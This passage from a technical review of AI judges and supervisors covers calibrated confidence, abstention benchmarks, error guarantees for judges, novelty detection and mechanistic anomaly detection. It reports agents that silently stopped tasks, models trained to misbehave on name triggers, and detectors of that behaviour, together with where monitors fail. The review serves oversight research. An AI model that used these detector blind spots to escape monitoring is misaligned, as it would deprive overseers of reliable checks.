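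Hsiao's main conclusion is that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probability on leading models. The evidence comes from four GPT models that rated summaries, because the other companies' latest models don't provide token probabilities. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence held up better than token probability on qualities that human experts disagreed about. For the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, token probability held up better. The instructions also differed, with a rating scale for token probability and a true-or-false question for stated confidence, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to retest when a new model replaces an old one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so any claim about calibration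 has to specify the signal.

### Do models decline when they should?

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models recognize their limits by giving them more than 35,000 questions they shouldn't answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, as Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date. An AI judge, which matched human labels 88% of the time, decided which responses counted as abstaining.

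*AgentAbstain* tests more recent models and asks them to act as well as answer. Each of its 263 pairs has a task the model should complete and a copy it should decline because of one change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. On average, the 17 models correctly completed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and declined 59.1% of those they should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining those they should.

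When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence from one of its tools. In 17.8% of all runs where the agent should have declined, it stopped without saying that it was declining. That does no direct harm, but a supervisor that did this would leave a case undecided without passing it to anyone.

The most recent figures concern factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on questions from fields such as law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The lowest rates in autumn 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly would give wrong answers to 20% of all questions at a rate of 50%, but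 to fewer than 2% at a rate of 4%.

A low rate alone is not enough, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score. It adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so it still rewards answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

These tests are relevant to judging because a model that doesn't know a fact will struggle to check it in someone else's answer, and a model that rarely admits ignorance may also rarely choose "unsure" when it grades. But a judge has an answer in front of it and often only two possible verdicts, so a blind guess is right half the time, whereas a blind guess at an obscure date is almost always wrong. If a judge's confidence helps predict whether its verdict is right, we can also treat verdicts below a confidence threshold as abstentions, even if the model would never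 write "I don't know".

Confidence measures that work well for answering questions may not work for judging. Earlier research had found that token probability and stated confidence worked well on questions with a small set of possible answers. When Jung and colleagues used them for judging, both were badly overconfident, even though the judge had only two labels to choose from. To know whether a judge's confidence is reliable, a developer has to test it on the kind of verdicts the judge will give.

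### Training for calibration

Work by Damani and colleagues and others, cited in *Position* (2026), shows that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make them more so. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not train the model to state an accurate probability.

One solution is to include the stated probability in the reward. Let c be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the judge states. The reward is

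c − (q − c)².

If the judge's true chance of being right is p and it states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. A judge with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states complete certainty. When the judge reports its chances accurately, the expected reward is p², so becoming more accurate still increases the reward. The fixed penalties in the previous section teach a model to answer above one particular threshold, while this reward teaches it the probability itself, so the developer can choose the threshold later or change it when review costs change.

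The benefits of calibration training seem to carry over to new domains, but only partly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* fine-tuned models with CalibSFT, then measured calibration using several samples per question. On the kind of question used in training, expected calibration error fell from 17.6% to 9.7%. On other kinds, it fell from 30.5% to 18.2%, a large improvement but still slightly worse than the untrained models' 17.6% on the first kind. These models were answering questions, so the result may not hold for judges.

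Small models may be harder to train to report their confidence accurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how often it gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The planned experiment failed, and the training worked only after a later change to the method.

All training of this kind requires labels that show when the model is right. *Position* notes that a model cannot determine this itself, so the labels have to come from elsewhere. For a judge, they come from cases where people or a reliable program have already established the correct verdict. Developers can get plenty of these cases for short factual answers, but far fewer for work that people find hard to judge.

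## Can the verdicts a judge does give be guaranteed?

Judges are often overconfident, so setting the confidence threshold at 0.9 doesn't ensure that 90% of accepted verdicts are right. A developer can instead choose the threshold by checking a sample of verdicts against human labels. This can support a guarantee such as "with 90% probability, we have chosen a threshold at which humans disagree with at most 10% of accepted verdicts". The judge's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, though a judge with poor confidence estimates will abstain more. The guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the sample, and it assumes the human labels are correct.

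### Choosing the threshold

In Jung and colleagues' procedure, the user sets two numbers. The target, α, is the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, where an error means disagreeing with the human label. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold with an error rate above α.

1. Collect a calibration set, which is a random sample of the cases the judge will face, each with a human label. If several people label a case, use the majority's choice.
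2. Run the judge on every case and record its verdict and confidence.
3. Start from a very strict threshold. Count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop the first time the bound exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.

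Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration cases and 10 of the verdicts are wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. If the target is also 5%, this may look good enough, but the sample could be a lucky one. If the true error rate is R, the probability of seeing 10 errors or fewer is

P = Σ C(200, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 10.

| True error rate | Chance of 10 errors or fewer in 200 |
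|---|---|
| 5% | 58% |
| 6% | 34% |
| 7% | 17% |
| 7.6% | 10% |
| 8.3% | 5% |

With δ at 0.1, the upper bound is 7.6%, so this threshold fails a 5% target but passes a 10% one. To pass at 5%, the judge could make at most 5 errors in 200. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the observed error rate. For example, 100 errors in 2,000 gives a bound of about 5.7%.

Here is an invented run of the whole procedure with 500 calibration cases, a 10% target and δ at 0.1:

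| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 280 | 19 | 6.8% | 9.1% | pass |
| 0.80 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% | 11.1% | fail, so stop |
| 0.75 | 420 | 33 | 7.9% | 9.8% | never tested |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.85, which gives 56% coverage. A threshold of 0.75 would have passed on its own and raised coverage to 84%, but the procedure stops before reaching it.

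### Why the guarantee holds

If a single threshold is fixed in advance and the calibration cases are independent random draws, the number of errors among the accepted cases follows a binomial distribution with the true error rate R. The upper bound falls below R only if the sample has so few errors that the probability of seeing that few was below δ. So the bound is wrong for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

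Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but this loosens the bound on the error rate. With 100 thresholds, the upper bound for 10 errors in 200 would rise from 7.6% to 11.6%.

Jung and colleagues avoid this cost with fixed-sequence testing, which is the rule of going through the thresholds in a set order and stopping at the first failure. Consider the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is above the target. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it passes this one, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds come later. If the procedure could skip a failure and try again at 0.75, this argument would break down. The developer also has to fix the thresholds and their order before looking at the labels. (The proof in the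 paper covers a single threshold and then applies the result to the chosen one. The argument about the first bad threshold is what justifies that step.)

### How it did against human judgments

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, each with pairs of summaries and human choices between them. They used three judges, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to the next judge, and if GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. The procedure calibrates each judge on the cases left by the earlier ones and allows each calibration a failure probability of δ/3, so the total chance of failure is at most δ.

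The target was 90% agreement with humans, with δ at 0.1 and 500 calibration cases. The experiment was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.9, assuming perfect calibration | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with an observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
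| Three judges, fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method also used the labelled cases but treated the observed error rate as the true rate, and it missed the target in more than half the runs. Fixed-sequence testing had almost the same coverage and met the target about as often as the theory guarantees. However, it also used two extra judges, which may explain part of the difference.

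A developer has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it is among the unlucky tenth. An unlucky set did little harm in this experiment, where Jung and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 88.6% to 92.4% across the runs. Stricter targets reduced coverage sharply, from 77.9% at a target of 80% agreement to 28.9% at a target of 95%.

### A guarantee that holds on average

SCOPE, the method from Badshah and colleagues, also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, but only on average over possible calibration sets. For a given threshold, it adds α for each correct verdict accepted in the calibration set and subtracts 1 − α for each wrong one. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold at which this total is at least 1, a margin meant to cover the worst effect a single new case could have.

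With a 5% target and 200 accepted cases, SCOPE allows up to 9 errors, since 191 × 0.05 − 9 × 0.95 = 1, while fixed-sequence testing allows only 5. SCOPE therefore tends to accept more verdicts, but it offers less assurance about the one calibration set a developer has. At a 10% target, its error rates averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% for four judges on three benchmarks, so even a small spread between calibration sets would put the error rate over 10% for many of them.

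Badshah and colleagues' theorem is too strong. It states that the average stays within the target whenever calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of cases and its confidence is random noise. The true error rate is then 12% at every threshold, so with a 10% target, SCOPE should accept nothing. But it will accept some verdicts whenever the judge is right on its ten most confident calibration cases, which happens with probability 0.88¹⁰, or 28%. The verdicts it accepts are wrong 12% of the time. The proof fails because it treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though SCOPE used only the calibration cases to choose the threshold.

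Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains the underlying difficulty. Standard conformal risk control, the family of methods SCOPE builds on, needs a loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among accepted verdicts doesn't qualify, since raising the threshold can increase it. For a closely related rule, he proves that the average error rate is at most

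α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases and K measures how far the chosen threshold can move along the ranked cases when one case is removed. With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration cases and an average K of 5, the extra term is about 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when confidence ranks cases reasonably well, which fits SCOPE's good results in practice. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route: the excess error shrinks as the calibration set grows, but cannot in general be eliminated without further assumptions.

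### Searching for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers as SCOPE, returns to a high-probability bound, using the same exact binomial bound as Jung and colleagues with δ = 0.05. Its judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The method sets one confidence threshold for verdicts from memory and another for verdicts after a web search.

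The search step raised coverage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 5% to 74% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers at a 20% target. The paper attributes the gain to the retrieved evidence, but in its own control experiment, where the judge received the search instructions with the space for results left empty, coverage was still 57%. This suggests that the different wording alone changed the judge's confidence enough to produce most of the gain on these questions.

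The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method searches a large grid of pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The researchers also tried a version with a Bonferroni correction for this search, which does have a valid proof:

| Question set and target error rate | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
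|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA, 10% | 87% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 74% | 30% |

They argue that the correction is far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and they use the uncorrected version for their main results. Its average error rate stayed within the target in every configuration, but an average over 100 splits doesn't show how often individual splits exceeded the target, which is what δ is meant to limit. Jung and colleagues' method for calibrating several judges might work better here. It would set the first threshold, then set the second on the remaining cases, with half of δ for each. This avoids searching over pairs of thresholds, but each stage would have to meet the target separately.

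### Errors among accepted cases or among all cases

| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Disagreement with the human label among accepted verdicts | Holds for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets |
| SCOPE | The same | On average over calibration sets, plus a small excess |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Wrong verdicts on factual answers among accepted verdicts | Holds for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets, if the thresholds are fixed in advance |

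All three limit errors as a share of accepted verdicts. A developer could instead limit wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including escalated ones. If a judge accepts 25% of cases and gets 10% of those wrong, 2.5% of all cases end with a wrong verdict that nobody reviews. This share cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, so standard conformal risk control applies without an extra term. But the guarantee is less useful to someone relying on a particular verdict, because a judge that accepted 10% of cases and got half of those wrong would still satisfy a 5% limit.

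### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. SCOPE needs exchangeability, and the binomial bound needs the slightly stronger condition of independent draws from one source. Most of the experiments satisfy these conditions by design, because the researchers split one dataset at random. These experiments confirm that the methods work when the assumption is true, but a deployed judge may face cases from a different source.

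Two tests did use data that differed from the calibration data. Jung and colleagues calibrated on comparisons between one group of chatbots and tested on comparisons between others. At a target of 90% agreement, the method still succeeded in 90.7% of runs, with 31.8% coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches about three months later. Many of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the target. Both results are encouraging, but the changes were mild. The unseen chatbots answered the same kinds of user requests, and the later searches used the same questions.

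*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* recommends recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model it judges. This is hard to do during training because the supervised model changes at every update. Badshah and colleagues also say that strategic behaviour by models could weaken the guarantee. A later section covers inputs chosen to defeat the judge.

A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the 200 accepted cases in the worked example were 180 short answers with 4 errors and 20 long proofs with 6 errors. The overall error rate is 5%, but it is about 2% on short answers and 30% on proofs. If proofs later make up half of the accepted cases, the overall rate will rise to about 16%, even if the judge's error rate on each type stays the same.

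Even if the mix stays the same, the average hides the high error rate on proofs. The developer can calibrate on proofs separately, but that requires more labels. With δ at 0.1, even a judge that makes no errors needs at least 22 accepted proofs to meet a 10% error target. The guarantees also treat all errors equally, so most of the permitted errors could be bad outputs that the judge passed. A developer who worries mainly about those can run the procedure on "pass" verdicts alone and set a stricter target for them.

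### Human labels as the standard

Jung and colleagues guarantee that a judge's verdicts agree with people's, but people can be wrong. In one of their examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" was. One response is four words long, and the other is a paragraph that refers to Tesla as "she". Every annotator preferred the paragraph, and so did Mistral-7B, so the verdict counts as correct. That preference may be reasonable given the alternative. But if human labellers consistently overlook some kind of mistake, a judge that also overlooks it will appear reliable during calibration. The guarantee can be no better than the human labels, which may be less accurate when the work is hard to check.

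The judges tended to abstain where people disagreed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the judges gave a verdict, compared with 82% when the judges abstained. This suggests that many abstentions were on questions without a clear answer. A verdict can therefore match the majority even though a sizeable minority of people would reject it.

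The choice of labels can also determine whether a guarantee is achievable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used another language model to label its data by comparing each answer with a reference answer. With these labels, a judge reached 56% coverage at a 15% target on one set of questions. When an answer had to match the reference word for word to count as correct, coverage fell to zero, because the stricter labels marked many of the judge's sound verdicts as errors.

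### Meeting the target by abstaining

If no threshold meets SCOPE's condition, SCOPE abstains on everything, and Badshah and colleagues count the guarantee as satisfied. Strict error targets can lead to almost as much abstention. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, SCOPE accepted 1.8% of verdicts from the smallest judge and 7.2% from the largest. At the same target, all four judges in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* had roughly zero coverage on one set of factual questions. An error guarantee therefore means little unless the developer also reports coverage.

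The targets in these experiments, mostly between 5% and 25%, would be far too loose for a supervisor that approves dangerous commands. Stricter targets need many more labels. With δ at 0.1, a 1% target requires at least 230 accepted calibration cases with no errors, and a 0.1% target requires 2,302. The error rate of the labels also has to be lower than the target. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong on about 2% of cases, and with a large calibration set it will almost never pass a 1% target.

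## Can a supervisor recognise an unfamiliar case?

The guarantees in the previous section cover only cases like those in the calibration set, so a supervisor needs a way to notice a different kind of case. Its confidence may not drop on such a case. JEV, for example, stayed highly confident on free-text replies, even though its judgments of them were barely better than chance. Novelty detection instead tests whether an input comes from a different source than the supervisor's training or calibration data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution. Detectors usually beat chance at this, but no known method works on every kind of unfamiliar input, and theorists have proved that none can without assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

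### Novelty and uncertainty

A judge can have low confidence on a familiar case, such as a choice between two equally good essays of the kind it grades every day, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to divide all its probability between the two. Given a picture of an airplane, it may answer "dog" with near certainty because the picture has some feature that separates dogs from cats. A judge that can only answer "pass" or "fail" has the same problem, since its two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input.

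Some changes to an input don't change the right answer, such as noise in a photograph or a different font in an essay. Researchers call this covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that was missing from the training data. A supervisor should usually handle covariate shift itself and escalate semantic shift, but a detector that only measures how unusual an input is may flag both.

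### Four scores for novelty

A neural classifier first turns an input into a long list of numbers, its features z. A final layer then turns the features into one number per class, called the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on.

The simplest novelty score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class:

MSP = max over c of exp(ℓ_c) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

A low value is treated as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. For a judge, this value is the token-based confidence described earlier, so it can't be used to detect unfamiliar cases on which the judge is confident.

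The energy score keeps information that the probabilities lose:

energy = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c)

Suppose a judge's logits for "pass" and "fail" are 9 and 3 on one case and 3 and −3 on another. The judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.998 both times, because only the difference between the logits matters. The energy, which some papers define with the opposite sign, is about 9 in the first case and 3 in the second. If familiar cases usually have an energy near 9, the second case may be unfamiliar.

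The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. A developer computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, along with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class average:

distance = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance expresses the distance in units of normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 3 units from the average adds 9 to the score for the first feature but only 0.09 for the second.

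The fourth score comes from a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) for the familiar data. The novelty score is −log p(x), so inputs with low density count as novel. This score can mislead in high dimensions, where the densest region can contain almost none of the data. For a standard bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units away from it. An input at the centre would get the lowest possible novelty score even though such inputs practically never occur. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) discusses this problem and proposes instead converting the input into random noise with a reversible model, then checking whether the result looks like typical noise.

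### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better versions of these scores won't solve the problem, because the scores don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A score based on logits measures whether the model is unsure which known label to give, and a score based on features measures whether the input's features are far from those seen in training.

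Their clearest experiment used a small image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at separating dogs from the three training classes. (Here AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than right verdicts from wrong ones.)

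To measure how much of the failure comes from the features rather than the score, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has this advantage, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar data in advance. Even so, on four models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that holds only for detectors that divide the features with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, compared linear and non-linear detectors trained on the unfamiliar data, which performed almost identically. On three of its five tasks, the linear detector scored about 0.50, so the features held essentially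 no usable signal.

Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases, a detector has to use the right directions in feature space to find it. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset from familiar data raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

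Scores based on uncertainty can also mistake familiar cases for unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar cases for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so high uncertainty about the correct label is appropriate even though the photographs are familiar. These photographs were hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones (AUROC around 0.6). Across 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

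One test, which used text, is closer to what a judge does. A language model called BART had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right 96% of the time. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted over 95% of the pairs in one outside dataset and over 92% in another, which is about as many as random scores would accept. The first dataset has the same task with different sentences, so failing to flag its pairs as unfamiliar may do little harm. The second pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them, which BART had not learned to judge.

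The objection to generative models is that p(x) describes only the familiar data. How likely an input x is to be unfamiliar depends on the density of unfamiliar data at x divided by the density of familiar data there. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of both curves, gives 0.92. It does better because it ranks values by how far right they are, and the unfamiliar ones happen to be on the right. Nobody could know to use that model without knowing where the unfamiliar data lies.

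### Scale, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger models trained on more varied data learn richer features, which improves novelty detection. But the improvement is slow for unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones. The largest model in Li and colleagues' comparison was trained on internet-scale image data, yet even the linear classifier with access to the unfamiliar images had more than 5% error on a hard test.

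Ensembles are supposed to help because several models that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The total uncertainty of an ensemble splits into two parts:

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

The disagreement comes from having too little data to settle which model is right, so it shrinks as the data grows. With unlimited familiar data it would disappear, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with a final layer trained on fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew. This is a good reason not to treat disagreement as a measure of novelty, but it doesn't show that ensembles are useless. The argument assumes that the data eventually determines the model, while large networks that agree on all the training data can still disagree elsewhere. (A later section covers reward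 models whose uncertainty depends on distance from their training data.)

Outlier exposure trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated inputs, by penalising it when it assigns unequal probabilities to the classes. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images. A supervisor with this problem would escalate or misjudge cases it could previously handle.

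Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. One classifier was trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a "none of these" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there. Similarly, a judge trained to escalate past unusual cases may miss new ones that don't resemble them.

### Replies since the critique

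The best reply accepts that confidence and membership in the training data are different things, then tries to measure both. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, note that a classifier uses only part of its features to compute the logit for its chosen class. If w is the list of weights for that class, the features split into two parts at right angles:

z = z∥ + z⊥, where z∥ = (z · w / |w|²) w

The first part determines the logit, which measures how strongly the classifier supports its answer. The second part, z⊥, doesn't affect the logit, but it tends to point in a consistent direction for real members of a class. If an airplane resembles a dog only in the features that matter for "dog", its z⊥ may point in a different direction. CORE measures the angle between z⊥ and the class's usual direction, puts this measurement and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

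Yang and colleagues tested CORE and 16 other methods on five combinations of image classifier and training data, each with eight unfamiliar datasets. The last column below is the share of unfamiliar images that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | Average AUROC | Worst of the five | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.727 | 0.448 | 76% |
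| Mahalanobis distance | 0.745 | 0.636 | 78% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.744 | 71% |
| Energy | 0.806 | 0.772 | 66% |
| CORE | 0.849 | 0.808 | 59% |

CORE's main advantage is that it never failed badly, whereas several other methods did well on one classifier and fell below chance on another. But it still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. If 20 out of 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, it would flag 8 of them along with 49 familiar ones, and accept the other 12. It also helps only if the features capture what makes an input unfamiliar, and the CORE paper reports that it weakens when the new classes closely resemble the old ones.

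Some reported failures occur because the model had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, which is far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, which the model had seen in training, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This mistake doesn't explain the dog experiment, since that classifier had never trained on dogs, and Balachandran found no clear sign of it in 24 standard pairs of datasets.

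After the error was fixed, detectors trained with labelled unfamiliar examples still outperformed those trained without them. The gap was largest on a dataset of newsgroup posts. When posts about Mac hardware were the unfamiliar class, detectors trained without labelled examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while one trained with them scored 0.88. The model's internal response to the posts contained information about their novelty, but the detectors could not use it without labelled examples.

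A different approach is to measure novelty with several numbers instead of one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that any single score misses some changes. Many different inputs share the same score, so the mix of inputs can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. If algebra and geometry proofs receive the same spread of scores, for example, a sudden switch to only geometry won't change that spread. The paper's method takes several measurements while a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes noise from the input in stages. It matched or beat leading detectors and could also tell which kind of change had occurred. That would be useful for escalation, because a corrupted file and a new type of task should go to different people.

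### Why no detector works for everything

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a learner that sees only familiar data could become good at detecting unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if, given enough familiar examples, a single method can get as close as we like to the best available detector in each situation. Detection is not learnable if the set includes every possible pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data.

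The reason is that very different situations can produce the same training data. Suppose a judge has trained on short proofs. If the unfamiliar cases are poems, the best policy is to accept anything that looks like a short proof. If they include many flawed texts that look just like short proofs, the best policy may be to flag some or all of them. The training data is identical in both situations, so the judge can't learn from it which policy is better, however much it has. A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors scored by AUROC.

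*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that detection can still be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, because the boundary between them could lie anywhere in the gaps between training examples. Detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a known minimum distance, because a detector can then flag everything farther than that distance from all its training examples. This catches every unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rare as examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the two don't overlap and either kind of data has a sufficiently smooth density.

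These results rule out a universal detector but allow detectors that work on particular tasks. Such detectors rely on the assumption that familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, which is hard for a developer to justify. Cats and dogs may be well separated in some description of the images, but they overlapped in the features that the three-class classifier had learned. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different methods for different situations.

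### Looking at the cause of an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how a model produced its output rather than how unusual the input was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, developed it while working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in place, or if a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras. A person who sees only the predicted images can't tell these cases apart.

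The proposed method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal computation leads it to predict a diamond in those cases.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, flag the case.

This differs from ordinary novelty detection because a model may process a strange input in the normal way, or a normal-looking input in a strange way. Similarly, a judge may approve an answer because it is correct, as in the trusted cases, or because some other feature happens to sway the judge.

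The second step is the hard one. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. It is still working on the problem, and *Returning to ARC*, a post by its new executive director, gives ARC's main focus for the next six months as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. Other researchers have tried easier substitutes for these explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares a new input with trusted ones using influence functions, which estimate how strongly two examples depend on the same parts of a model.

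Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a broad test of simple detectors. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one from a "Bob" group. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice names, and were then tested on detecting the Bob behaviour in hard questions with names they had not seen. Most detectors measured how far the model's activations, or estimates of each component's effect on the answer, were from those recorded on the easy Alice questions.

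The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors for four of the ten question sets.

| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the low detection scores for Llama on other question sets are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama never properly learned the Bob behaviour on those sets. Llama did learn it for populations and sentiment, so the low scores there are real detection failures. The population set was also flawed, because the balance of correct answers differed greatly between the easy and hard questions.

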